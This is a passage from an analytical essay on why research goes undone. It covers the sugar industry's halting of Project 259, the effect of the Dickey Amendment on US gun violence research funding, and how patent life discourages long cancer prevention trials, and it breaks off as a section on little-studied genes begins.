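The foundation had long used "value" in a narrow sense, so Hickson's rating may be less damning than it looks beside a report of unwelcome results. H. B. Hass, then the foundation's president, told sugar beet technologists in a 1954 speech, *What's New in Sugar Research?*, that it asked of every proposal what value the work would have for the sugar industry if it succeeded. Hass had refused on this basis to pay for the first chemical synthesis of sucrose, although he admired the work and compared it to climbing Mount Everest. The synthesis was of no use to the industry, but it posed no threat to sugar sales either.

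If the same policy still applied in 1970, "nil" could mean that an unfinished study of germ-free rats would never help sell sugar. It could equally mean that the findings were unwelcome, because a damaging result also has no value to the industry. Under such a policy, a foundation can drop unfavorable research out of ordinary commercial interest, without anyone deciding to hide it.

Kearns and colleagues read the refusal in light of the foundation's earlier conduct. In 1965 it had secretly paid Harvard nutritionists for a review, published in 1967, that discounted the evidence linking sucrose to heart disease. In *Science* in February 2018, the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed the wider story of a "sugar conspiracy". A CUNY SPH press release, *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), sets out their argument. The Harvard group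 had just completed a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The sugar industry learned of this and paid the group to elaborate on a view it already held. Food companies commonly funded research at the time, and authors did not have to disclose the funding.

Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that the reviewers had judged the evidence on sugar by a double standard, and cited Project 259 as another example of the industry's conduct. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that records from a single industry give too narrow a view and need to be weighed against what other funders did. They did not discuss why Pover's funding stopped, so their criticism leaves that question open. But it weakens the argument that Project 259 was part of a pattern, because paying scientists who already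 agree with a funder is different from cutting off a scientist whose results the funder dislikes.

### A worked example

One way to weigh such evidence is to ask how probable each item would be under each of two explanations. Suppose that under "adverse results" the foundation would have paid for the last 12 weeks if the findings had looked good for sugar, and that under "ordinary management" it would have refused anyway. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 favors adverse results, a ratio below 1 favors ordinary management, and a ratio of 1 favors neither. The calculation starts with the odds before considering the evidence and multiplies them by each ratio in turn:

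final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

The numbers below are hypothetical and serve only to show how the reasoning works. Each cell lists, in order, the probability under adverse results, the probability under ordinary management, and their ratio.

| Evidence | Middle view | Skeptical of the charge | Suspicious of the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome findings arrived shortly before the refusal | 0.9 / 0.45 = 2 | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 |
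| Only 12 weeks of work remained unfunded | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 | 0.6 / 0.15 = 4 |
| Hickson rated the project "nil" | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 |
| The project was late and over budget | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |
| Funding continued for a year after the enzyme finding | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 |
| All ratios multiplied | 3 | 0.25 | 36 |

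The middle view starts at even odds and ends at 3 to 1 in favor of adverse results, a probability of 75 percent. The last item in the table usually gets too little attention. One might expect a foundation quick to drop unwelcome research to have stopped in September 1969, when it already knew about the enzyme. Someone suspicious of the foundation could reply that the danger became obvious only after the action against cyclamates a month later, and would treat the item as neutral.

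The skeptic ends at 1 to 4, or 20 percent, and the suspicious reader at 36 to 1, or about 97 percent. Both accept the same facts but disagree, mainly about how often the foundation abandoned projects so near the end and what "nil" meant. The starting odds matter too. With the middle ratios, someone who starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the charge is true ends at 3 to 4, or 43 percent, while someone who starts at 4 to 1 ends at 12 to 1, or 92 percent. A reader who raises the starting odds because of the Harvard review would count it twice by also adding it to the table as a separate item.

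The same caution applies to items within the table. Multiplying is valid only if we estimate each probability given the evidence already counted. A manager who thinks a project worthless will naturally refuse to extend it, so the rating and the refusal may reflect a single judgment. Once we know the foundation would not pay even for the last 12 weeks, a rating of "nil" is unsurprising under either explanation. If the rating's probability under ordinary management rises from 0.4 to 0.7, its ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1, and the middle result drops from 75 to 63 percent. Delay and overspending share a row for the same reason, since the Association says that one caused the other. The refusal has no row because we assume it under both explanations.

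A result of 63 percent would make adverse results somewhat more likely than not. A cover-up would be less likely than that, because "adverse results" also includes the possibility that the foundation merely followed Hass's rule and spent its money on more useful work.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

The best evidence would be how the foundation treated other late projects, especially those with favorable results. If it usually extended their funding by a few weeks, the refusal to Pover looks like a response to the findings, but if it cut them off just as readily, delay and cost are enough to explain it. Hass's speech offers one suggestive case. When experiments in the early 1950s found sucrose much better value than a rival sugar in bread, the foundation had two other laboratories repeat them. It was evidently willing to spend more on a favorable result, but it did so because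 people in the industry refused to believe the result, and this was nearly two decades before Project 259. Project 269 is closer in time, but Kearns and colleagues describe no missed deadline or request for an extension for it.

Historians may already have the records for some of this comparison. Hickson's September 1970 assessment also covered the foundation's other projects, and those ratings would help show whether he commonly rated unfinished work "nil" or reserved that rating for unwelcome results. Kearns found no papers from Project 259 listed in the foundation's published volume on its research from 1943 to 1972. Someone could use it to count how many other projects produced no papers, and to check whether this happened more often when the findings were unfavorable.

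Other evidence probably exists outside the 319 documents that Kearns found. Those had belonged to Roger Adams, a chemist on the foundation's scientific advisory board, so they contain what one adviser received and kept, and may not include letters between Hickson and Pover or between the foundation and the British Nutrition Foundation. A letter from before the refusal in which the foundation tried to arrange the handover would count strongly against the charge, since a funder that wanted to suppress a study would be unlikely to look for someone else to finish it. If such a letter had a probability of 0.1 under adverse results and 0.5 under ordinary management, finding it would lower the middle estimate from 75 to 38 percent. Evidence that Pover himself looked for money would not lower the estimate in the same way, because a scientist who has lost a grant will look for another whatever the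 reason for the loss. Gaine told Carey that the historians were welcome to see the Association's archives, which are the obvious place to look for the letter.

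## Gun violence research in the United States: comparing funding with deaths

In 1996 the US Congress took money away from research on gun violence, and it gave its reasons far more openly than the sugar foundation did. It began funding such research again more than twenty years later. During that gap, two researchers tried to measure the neglect by comparing government spending on research into each major cause of death with the number of deaths from that cause.

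### What the 1996 clause forbade

The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) opened an injury center in the early 1990s and funded some gun research. Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, introduced a clause under which none of the CDC's injury prevention money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". Congressional Digest's *Gun Violence Research* (2015) traces this restriction to a 1993 study which concluded that keeping a gun in the home raised the risk of homicide. Dickey argued that the agency's recommendations showed "an emotional antigun agenda", according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (Schwartz, 2019).

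The clause, now known as the Dickey Amendment, did not forbid research on guns. Congress dealt with the money separately. An earlier bill would have cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million, the amount the agency had reportedly spent on gun violence research the year before. The final law kept the money in the budget, but the accompanying report assigned it to the study of traumatic brain injuries. Such instructions are not always legally binding, but Schwartz points out that ignoring this one could have hurt the CDC politically.

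CDC officials later told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had read the clause as a ban on advocacy, not research. They said they had limited their work on guns less because of the wording than because they had lost the money and learned that Congress might cut more if the research continued.

### Expected funding and the residual

In 2015, David Stark, a physician, heard a radio report about the clause and decided to test its effects statistically. The resulting two-page research letter, Stark and Shah (2017), *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, is now the most familiar evidence that the subject is underfunded.

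They took the 30 leading causes of death in the United States from 2004 to 2014, leaving out vague categories such as "all other diseases". For each cause they added up the federal grants listed in a government database from 2004 to 2015, and counted the papers in MEDLINE, an index of medical research. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the death rates and the funding:

log(expected funding) = a + b × log(death rate)

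The constants a and b are chosen to bring the line as close as possible to all 30 causes. Logarithms keep heart disease and cancer, which are far larger than the others, from dominating the result. A second line was fitted the same way for publications.

The *residual* is the distance between a cause's position and the line. For gun violence, the line predicted $1.4 billion, and the government spent $22 million, or 1.6 percent of that. In base-10 logarithms, the residual is about 7.3 − 9.1, or −1.8. A residual of zero means that a cause received the expected amount, and −1 means that it received a tenth of it. Stark and Shah also divided each residual by its estimated standard error, which puts all the causes on a common scale and makes unusual ones easy to spot. For publications, the line predicted 38,897 papers on gun violence and they found 1,738, or 4.5 percent, which was further below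 the prediction than for any other cause.

"Expected" here means typical of the other causes of death, and the number of papers does not typically rise in proportion to deaths. The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported that the model predicted 43,390 papers for motor vehicle accidents, which had a death rate of 12.3 per 100,000, against 10.4 for guns. Together with the prediction for guns, this implies that a cause with twice the deaths would have only somewhat over 50% more papers. The line describes how American research effort was distributed, with whatever biases that distribution already had, so it does not show how much research a cause deserves.

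### Falls as a control case

Gun violence had the second-lowest research funding relative to its death rate. Falls had the lowest, although Congress had passed no clause about falls and no lobby campaigned against studying them. A very large negative residual can therefore arise without political interference. In terms of the likelihood ratios applied to Project 259, the residual for guns is weak evidence of interference, because an injury neglected for other reasons might well have a similar residual.

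Stark and Shah acknowledge that injury research has generally lacked support, citing an article by Jagger and Dietz from 1986, ten years before the clause. Comparing guns with other injuries partly controls for this general neglect, and gun research still trails research on motor vehicles and poisoning in both funding and publications. Motor vehicle research had less money than the line predicted but slightly more papers, 44,710 in all. The comparison with other injuries is better evidence that something held back gun research in particular, though it does not identify what.

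Falls are an imperfect control because research that might prevent fatal falls, such as work on brittle bones, may appear in the databases under other headings. This would make the shortfall for falls look worse than it is. The comparison with falls does not rule out interference by Congress, but it does mean that other evidence is needed to show it.

The gap is also so large that the clause probably doesn't explain most of it. If the CDC had kept spending $2.6 million a year from 2004 to 2015, it would have spent about $31 million, roughly 2 percent of the $1.4 billion that the line predicted. Even a program ten times as large would have spent less than a quarter of the predicted amount. Gun research was already tiny when Congress intervened, though it might have grown a great deal without the clause.

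### Deaths as a measure of importance

A funder could reject the comparison by denying that deaths measure importance. Stark and Shah point out that gun violence disproportionately affects the young and injures many more people than it kills. They conclude that a measure based on years of life lost, or lived with disability, would probably show an even larger gap. Such a measure would also make falls a weaker control, because they mostly kill old people.

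Death counts can be unreliable too. Stark and Shah stressed that guns killed about as many people as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but received 0.7 percent as much research funding. Their count of sepsis deaths came from death certificates, which recorded about 391,000 over eleven years. A 2016 CDC study estimated between 168,000 and 381,000 in a single year. Stark told The Trace that in hindsight he might have emphasized motor vehicles instead, because nobody contests those figures.

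The economist John Lott, who argues that gun ownership deters crime, criticized the comparison of funding with deaths before a House subcommittee. In *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, Lott (2019) objected to counting a dollar of research as equally valuable whatever the subject. Disease research may need laboratories and drug trials, whereas most social scientists who study guns can use data the FBI or the CDC already collected. The comparison also leaves out much work by economists and criminologists. Lott found that only about 3 percent of medical journal papers on firearms from 1992 to 2013 mentioned federal funding.

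These are good objections to treating $1.4 billion as the amount the government should have spent. The number of deaths helps us judge how important a problem is, but not how tractable it is or how much a useful study costs. The objection about cost is a weaker explanation for the missing papers, since cheap research should be easier to produce without a grant. And if most gun papers reuse existing data, that may be partly because nobody would pay to collect new data.

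### Publications before and after 1996

Several researchers have looked at trends, because data from only the years after the clause cannot show what it changed. *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, 2013) compared papers on firearms and young people with papers on other leading causes of death among the young. The comparison makes the design stronger, because anything that affected medical publishing as a whole should have affected both groups. Papers on firearms still increased between 1991 and 2010, but by less than expected.

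Advocates on both sides have made bolder claims. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for gun control, announced in a press release, *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016), that articles on the subject had fallen by 64 percent after 1996. Lott told Congress that such research "never actually declined". The disagreement is mostly about whether to count firearms papers or measure their share of all medical papers. By Lott's count, the number of firearms papers in medical journals stayed roughly level from 1996 to 2012, while the number of all medical papers rose by 133 percent. The share devoted to firearms would have fallen by 57 percent, close to the figure Lott was disputing.

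The share is more relevant to what the clause prevented, because a field that stays the same size while neighboring fields double has probably lost some research. But not every subject grows at the average rate, and gun deaths fell sharply in the later 1990s, which might have reduced interest in the subject even without the clause.

The timing does not fit the clause neatly either. In *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020) fitted trend lines whose slope could change at a few points, with the years of those changes estimated from the data. Gun violence papers as a share of all papers rose by about 18 percent a year from 1984 to 1996, then showed no clear trend until 2002. The share fell by about 8 percent a year until 2011 and then rose by about 20 percent a year until 2018.

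The rapid growth in publications ended around the time Congress adopted the clause, but output did not fall for another six years. Chien and colleagues plausibly attribute this delay to the time between a grant and its publications and to the cumulative effect of the restriction. The recovery is harder to explain, because it began around 2011, when Congress was extending the clause to every agency in the Department of Health and Human Services and had not restored the money. The Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012 and new money from private foundations probably contributed to the later growth. Federal funding was evidently not the only influence on how much scientists published.

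### The CDC and the National Institutes of Health

The 2011 extension applied the clause to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, so two agencies subject to the same wording can be compared. The NIH told the Government Accountability Office that it did not consider the clause so limiting and still supported research on violence prevention, including firearm safety. In 2013 it used the word "firearm" in a funding announcement for the first time. By Lott's count, the NIH supplied nearly 99 percent of the firearms research money in the federal grants database from 2011 to 2014.

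The wording therefore cannot have been what stopped the CDC. Unlike the CDC, the NIH had not lost a sum equal to its spending on gun research, and its budget was far larger. In 2013 it also had the support of President Obama, but so did the CDC, which he had directed to resume the research. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, was not covered by the clause and funded gun studies throughout. The federal government did not ban gun research, but the CDC stopped work that it was legally free to continue.

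Congress later addressed the wording and the funding at different times, which helps to separate their effects. In March 2018, an explanatory statement from Congress acknowledged that the CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence, but Congress provided no funds. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Gun violence research funding blocked* reported that public health experts maintained little had changed. In December 2019 Congress agreed to $25 million a year, half for each agency, and left the clause in place, and grants for gun research then multiplied.

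### The case for the restriction

Defenders of the clause argued that the CDC had been presenting political campaigning as science. NRA-ILA (2019), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, described the agency's work in the 1990s as an attempt to give gun control the authority of government scientists. It argued that the clause merely applied the general rule against lobbying with public money to the issue of guns, and that journalists and academics had misrepresented it as a ban on research.

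Lott made a scientific version of this complaint in his testimony. The best-known public health study of guns in the home compared homicide victims with neighbors of the same sex, race and age range. Lott objected that people in danger are more likely to buy a gun, so guns could appear to cause deaths that were really due to the danger they were already in. By his account, a gun kept in the home was the murder weapon in only 8 of 444 cases. He also said that public health researchers ignore the benefits of gun ownership, such as deterring burglars.

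A funder that believes an agency has settled on its conclusions in advance has a respectable reason to doubt the value of the agency's studies, and independent reviewers can check that reason by examining the grants and papers. Confounding is also a serious concern in any study of this type. But it is a reason to do better studies, and moving the $2.6 million took money from good and bad gun research alike. A ban on advocacy would have met the stated complaint without changing the research budget.

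Defenders can reply that they objected only to who sponsored the research, since the Justice Department could still fund gun studies. This reply is stronger than critics usually allow, but it covers only part of the subject. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, found that health agencies were much more likely than the National Institute of Justice to support work on suicide, which accounts for over half of American gun deaths. Dickey eventually changed his mind and in 2015 publicly asked Congress to fund the research.

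Congress funded the research and had a political rather than commercial stake in the results, because many of its members and their supporters opposed the laws that the findings might have encouraged. The matching sum and Dickey's speech show that Congress withdrew the money deliberately, but not whether those who backed the withdrawal feared true findings or expected false ones.

### What happened when the money returned

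The Trace (2024) counted 127 federally funded projects worth at least $137.1 million since 2020, compared with $24.5 million in the previous five years. From 2020 to 2022, according to Lin and colleagues, the NIH awarded an average of $33.5 million a year and the CDC $16.3 million, both more than the $12.5 million Congress had set aside for each. Five federal agencies together awarded about $54 million a year, which is still less than half the annual amount implied by Stark and Shah's line, before adjusting for inflation.

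Researchers also entered the field. Cassandra Crifasi of Johns Hopkins University recalled that about 60 researchers attended a conference on firearms and young people in 2018, and that 700 attended a firearm research conference in 2023. Sonali Rajan of Columbia University published a first paper on guns without any funding and later had several doctoral students working on the subject. Massachusetts General Hospital applied for a grant to train an expert on youth substance use as a firearm researcher.

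Funding recovered unevenly, with seven states receiving 64 percent of the money and the University of Michigan alone receiving 23 percent. Kelly Drane of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns against gun violence, attributed this to a national shortage of researchers after the years without funding. "The field has to be rebuilt," she told The Trace. In 2019, a funder could truthfully have cited that shortage as a reason not to fund the research, though the lack of money had helped to cause it.

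Some questions remained unstudied even when money was available. In 2018 a panel of leading researchers asked for more work on where criminals' guns come from, but The Trace found that neither the CDC nor the NIH had since funded any. This may be because the subject belongs to law enforcement agencies. Restoring funding also does not give researchers access to the data, because another set of clauses, which Schwartz describes, forbids the federal firearms bureau to release its records of traced guns, with exceptions for law enforcement and national security.

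This sequence is stronger evidence than the residual. If gun research had been scarce because nobody could think of worthwhile studies or wanted to do them, new money should have attracted few applicants. The response makes both poor explanations for the earlier shortage and supports the researchers who said that lack of money had kept people away.

The growth after the new grants shows that a lack of funding had limited the research. It doesn't show that the research deserved the money, because almost any field grows when it is funded. Judging that would require knowing how reviewers rated the applications, including those they rejected, and whether the findings prevented more injuries than the same money would have prevented elsewhere. Publications had also been rising for years before 2020, so the new grants can't account for the whole recovery.

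### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off many CDC staff, including teams that worked on gun violence. The agency's Division of Violence Prevention lost an estimated three-quarters of its staff, according to the University of Michigan's firearm injury institute. Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025) reported that another round of layoffs in October eliminated the injury center's science office, which left the center unable to validate and publish its work.

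The April layoffs affected work on drowning, child abuse and other injuries as well as gun violence. The National Rifle Association's lobbyists welcomed the layoffs under the headline *No Fooling: Trump Administration Pares Back Anti-Gun CDC Center*, while Mark Rosenberg, the injury center's first director, protested in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025) that "there's nothing partisan about injuries". The administration was shrinking health agencies generally, so the layoffs alone are weak evidence that it was singling out gun research. The residual was weak evidence for much the same reason.

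The budget proposals for the 2026 fiscal year are more revealing. Both the president's request and the House bill would have ended the CDC's $12.5 million for firearm research. According to the *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organizations, the House bill would have reduced funding for the whole injury program from $761.4 million to $730.8 million. Apart from the firearm money, the program would have lost only about 2 percent. The House bill therefore did single out gun research, though the figures do not show whether the House thought the work biased, unimportant or politically unwelcome.

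The final law, passed in February 2026, kept $12.5 million for each agency. The Senate committee had asked the CDC to ensure that its awards supported "ideologically and politically unbiased research projects", which was a milder response to the old complaint about advocacy than removing the money. But an appropriation does not guarantee grants. *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (Kim, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the NIH's steady total budget hides deeper disruption. The CDC has also lost many of the people who ran its program. For 2027, the House bill would again eliminate the CDC's firearm research money, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

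## Cancer drug trials: commercial incentive or lack of scientific opportunity

Research can be scarce even when nobody has cut its budget or stopped a study. Drug companies invest heavily in cancer, but mostly in treatments for patients whose disease is already advanced. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) counted the trials listed in a US National Cancer Institute registry from 1973 to 2011. More than 17,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, and nearly 12,000 enrolled patients with metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body. About 6,000 enrolled patients with localized cancer, and only about 500 tested ways to prevent the disease. In the five years before the article appeared, US regulators approved eight drugs for the most advanced form of lung cancer, but they had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer.

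Early-stage cancer and prevention may offer fewer promising ideas, in which case companies are sensibly avoiding questions that are hard to make progress on. Or the ideas may exist, but the trials take so long that a company's patent has largely run out by the time it can sell the drug. In that case, the ordinary financial incentives of the companies funding trials would explain why they avoid this research.

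Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how much trials differ in length. One tested a drug for metastatic disease, followed patients for a median of 12.8 months, and took three years in all. The other tested a treatment for localized disease, followed patients for a median of 9.1 years, and took 18 years. A company, Cougar Biotechnology, paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

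### How a long trial uses up a patent

Drug companies almost always file for a patent before they test a drug on people. If they waited, a rival might file first, or news of the drug might leak and make it unpatentable. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, so a drug that needs a 5-year trial has about 15 years of protected sales left, and one that needs a 15-year trial has about 5. After that, other companies can sell cheap copies, and the company that paid for the trial earns little from the drug, even if it goes on helping patients for decades.

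A long trial is worse for society too, because patients have to wait and a better treatment may appear in the meantime. Budish and his co-authors therefore compare the company's loss with society's. Suppose that each year of use is worth a fraction δ of the year before, to allow for both the delay and the risk that the drug becomes obsolete. If the trial takes *t* years, then:

company's protected years = δ^t + δ^(t+1) + … + δ^19

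society's years of use = δ^t + δ^(t+1) + … without end

The table uses a hypothetical δ of 0.95.

| Length of trial | Years left on the patent | Company's protected years, discounted | Society's years of use, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| 15 years | 5 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| 20 years | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |

Lengthening the trial from 5 years to 15 reduces the benefit to society by 40 percent but reduces the company's protected sales by 75 percent. A company may therefore reject a slow project that would do more good than the fast one it chooses. Managers who care too much about quick returns, a problem economists call short-termism, would make this worse and could skew research toward short projects even if patents never expired.

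In practice, the gap between short and long trials is somewhat smaller. A 1984 law gives some drugs an extra half-year of patent life for each year in trials, up to five years, provided the total does not exceed 14. With the full extension, the drug with the 15-year trial would have about 10 protected years, still well short of 15. The model also assumes one patent per drug, but companies often file several. Durvasula and Ouellette (2026), in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, found no statistically clear relationship between how long a drug took to develop and how many patents it had, so companies do not seem to be using extra patents to make up for the lost time.

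### Cancers with an early sign of success

To test the explanation, Budish and colleagues sorted cancer patients into 201 groups by organ and stage. They used each group's five-year survival rate to predict how long a trial would take. Regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug extends life, and this takes longer to collect when patients live longer. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. The pattern remained when they adjusted for the number of patients, compared stages of the same cancer, or left out metastatic disease.

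This correlation fits both explanations, because cancers with better survival might also offer fewer scientific opportunities. The blood cancers, leukemias and lymphomas, provide a way to test which explanation is right. Regulators accept blood cell counts and related bone marrow measures as evidence that a drug for these cancers works. These measures are *surrogate endpoints*, early results that stand in for survival, so a company can finish a trial without waiting to see how long patients live. If long trials discourage companies, the shortage of trials for patients with good survival should disappear in blood cancers, but allowing a surrogate should make no difference if the shortage comes from a lack of scientific opportunity.

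The shortage did disappear among blood cancers, where the number of trials rose as survival improved instead of falling as it did among other cancers. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had between 60 and 112 percent more trials than other cancers, depending on the adjustment for market size. The comparison is imperfect because companies sometimes use surrogates for other cancers too. In a sample of 39 approved drugs, regulators had relied on surrogates for 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers and 53 percent in other cancers.

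Blood cancers might also have been easier to study. If they were, the paper argues, the deadliest blood cancers should have attracted extra trials too. Patients with those cancers die so soon that a surrogate endpoint saves little time, so extra trials would point to better scientific opportunities. The paper found no extra trials for these cancers.

This is a good answer to the claim that blood cancers as a group are easier to study, but a weaker one if the scientific advantage was concentrated in the blood cancers with better survival. Patients with some leukemias may live longer because researchers had found a productive line of treatment, which would also attract more trials. A surrogate can also improve the science. Sidney Farber, who discovered chemotherapy in 1948, worked on leukemia partly because white cell counts offered an accepted way to see whether a drug was working. Researchers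 who get results quickly can discard bad ideas sooner, so an early sign may make research easier as well as save patent life. The test makes it unlikely that a lack of scientific opportunity explains the whole pattern, but it can't fully separate the two causes.

### Public and private trials

Even if shorter trials attract more research, companies may not be neglecting anything, since a public-spirited funder would also prefer quick results. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately financed trials. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer public trials and about 13 percent fewer private ones. The private difference is about 50 percent larger than the public one, though they report it as 35 percent larger because they divide the gap by the private figure. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted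 more than 20 years and had a known sponsor.

The comparison is evidence of a commercial bias, but it also limits how much that bias can explain. Public agencies do not need a patent to recover their costs, yet their trials declined about two-thirds as steeply as companies' trials. Some of that decline may reflect harder science or a reasonable preference for speed. The comparison overstates the bias if the agencies deliberately filled gaps that companies had left, and understates it if they mostly tested new uses of drugs that companies had already developed, because their choices would then partly copy the companies' bias. Sponsor data were also missing for about half the trials, though this would distort the result only if the missing records were related to survival.

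The history of cancer prevention drugs supports the same conclusion. By 2011 US regulators had approved six, counting the cervical cancer vaccines as one. Four of the approvals relied on surrogate endpoints, and the other two, including that of tamoxifen for preventing breast cancer, rested mainly on publicly funded trials. No company had developed a prevention drug with its own money without relying on a surrogate. Six cases are too few to measure anything, but they show that prevention was scientifically feasible.

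### What the missing trials may have cost

Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life patients lost because trials for most cancers take longer than trials for blood cancers. They first measured how much five-year survival had improved between 1973 and 2003. They then asked what survival in other cancers would have been in 2003 if it had followed the same trend as in blood cancers. On average it would have been 13.2 percentage points higher. In their data, moving from no chance of surviving five years to certainty was worth 8.1 years of life, so the average loss per patient was:

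0.132 × 8.1 = 1.07 years

Applying this method to each group of Americans diagnosed in 2003 gave a total loss of about 890,000 life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, that loss amounts to $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

The range is wide, and even the middle figure includes more than the harm done by patents, because part of it is the benefit of getting any result sooner, which society would gain even if companies had no bias. The figure also assumes that treatments for other cancers could have improved as fast as those for blood cancers, so anyone who thinks blood cancers offered better scientific opportunities should expect a smaller loss.

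### Later evidence on patents

The 2015 article could not tell whether companies were responding to patents or to short-termism. *Patents and Research Investments* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2016), by the same three economists, acknowledges this. It estimates that one more year of patent life would increase research investment by 7 to 24 percent, but only on the "very strong assumption" that shorter trials encourage research solely by lengthening effective patent life. Most of the studies it reviews of countries that strengthened their patent laws found no increase in research by domestic firms. Companies develop drugs for a world market, so a change in one country may be too small to affect their research decisions.

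Better evidence on patents has since come from Gaessler and Wagner's *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (2019), which studied 920 drug candidates whose patents were challenged at the European Patent Office. A company that lost its patent still had some protection, because for a fixed period after its drug was approved, other firms could not use its trial data to get copies approved. But losing the patent often shortened the total period without competition.

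Companies may defend the patents on their most promising drugs harder, so simply comparing drugs that kept their patents with drugs that lost them would be misleading. Gaessler and Wagner instead relied on whether the examiner who had granted a patent took part in the case. The examiner's participation made the patent more likely to survive but had nothing to do with the drug's promise. Losing a year of protection lowered the chance of approval by about 3.5 percent, in a sample where 30.5 percent of projects succeeded. Companies usually dropped a project soon after losing the patent. The drug's chemistry had not changed, so a lack of scientific opportunity cannot explain these decisions. However, the effect was modest, and the study did not compare early-stage with late-stage cancer.

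Research on new uses for existing drugs shows a much larger effect. In *Missing Markets for Innovation*, Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025) followed drugs approved in the United States between 1985 and 2014. Ten years before generics were due, 7 percent of the drugs gained approval for at least one new use. That share fell each year, to almost zero once protection from generics ended. A company can still patent a new use then, but it can't stop doctors from prescribing the generic for it.

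Drugs with longer protection gained more new uses, and when protection ended, companies invested more in pills that combined several drugs, which they could still protect. These findings suggest that researchers had not simply run out of new uses by then, and they strongly support the general claim that companies abandon feasible research when they cannot profit from it. The data and method are new, but three of the four authors also wrote the 2015 article, so this is not an independent check on their thinking.

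The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, a US law that affects drug prices, has provided another test. It allows Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, to select small-molecule drugs, typically pills, for price negotiation after 7 years and biologics, which are more complex, after 11. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Postapproval Cancer Trials Fell After Inflation Reduction Act*, companies then funded fewer cancer trials of drugs already on the market, and trials of small-molecule drugs fell more. NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) describes earlier research in which industry-funded trials fell across many diseases but government-funded trials did not. The incentive explanation predicts this pattern. However, NPC is a pharmaceutical industry group, and drug companies benefit from evidence that price controls harm research.

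At least one study, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, claims to contradict the 2015 result. It found that companies mainly sponsor trials on breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, three of which have high survival rates even at stage III. The challenge is weak because the study compares organs without separating early from late disease. These cancers are also common, and Budish and colleagues had already adjusted for the number of patients.

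### Neglect without a wish for ignorance

None of this evidence suggests that drug companies feared what a prevention trial might find. They would presumably have welcomed a success if they could have profited from it. The sugar foundation, by contrast, is accused of ending Project 259 because it disliked the results.

The companies' decisions could still be deliberate. Cheap copies of metformin, a diabetes drug, went on sale in the United States in 2002, around the time oncologists began to suspect that it might also treat or prevent cancer. One oncologist quoted in the 2025 study recalled that companies withdrew once they realized the results would arrive after the patent had expired. The managers knew which study they were turning down, but they had nothing to gain from keeping anyone ignorant. Whether metformin works against cancer is still uncertain. The trial was both deprioritized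 and undone, for a reason that concerned the companies' income rather than the value of the question.

The remedy depends on why a company did not do the study. Longer protection might persuade a company that merely expected to lose money, but it would not persuade one that feared the answer. Budish and colleagues suggest starting the patent term when a drug reaches the market, subsidizing research that takes a long time, or accepting more surrogate endpoints. The last option depends on having measures that predict survival. A drug that lowers prostate specific antigen, a protein in the blood that rises with prostate cancer, may not help patients live longer. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2024) notes that the agencies that judge whether treatments are worth their cost strongly prefer final outcomes and want evidence that a surrogate is valid before accepting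 it.

Research to find a good surrogate can itself be neglected, because a company that pays for it also helps its rivals. The federally funded Framingham Heart Study followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Companies later won approval for many heart drugs by showing that the drugs lowered blood pressure or cholesterol.

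If the patent rules discourage useful research, lawmakers can do more to correct this than any single company can. They may still have good reason to leave the rules alone, because longer patent protection also keeps prices high on drugs that companies would have developed anyway.

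## Little-studied human genes: neglect without an interested funder

Patents give drug companies a commercial reason to avoid slow cancer trials. Research on human genes is also very uneven, although much of the money comes from public agencies that don't need to make a profit and have no obvious stake in which genes turn out to matter. Humans have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins. Scientists finished a first draft of the human genome around 2000 and have since found that many little-known genes play a part in disease. Yet most laboratories still work on genes that were already popular before the draft was finished.

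### The same proteins, decade after decade

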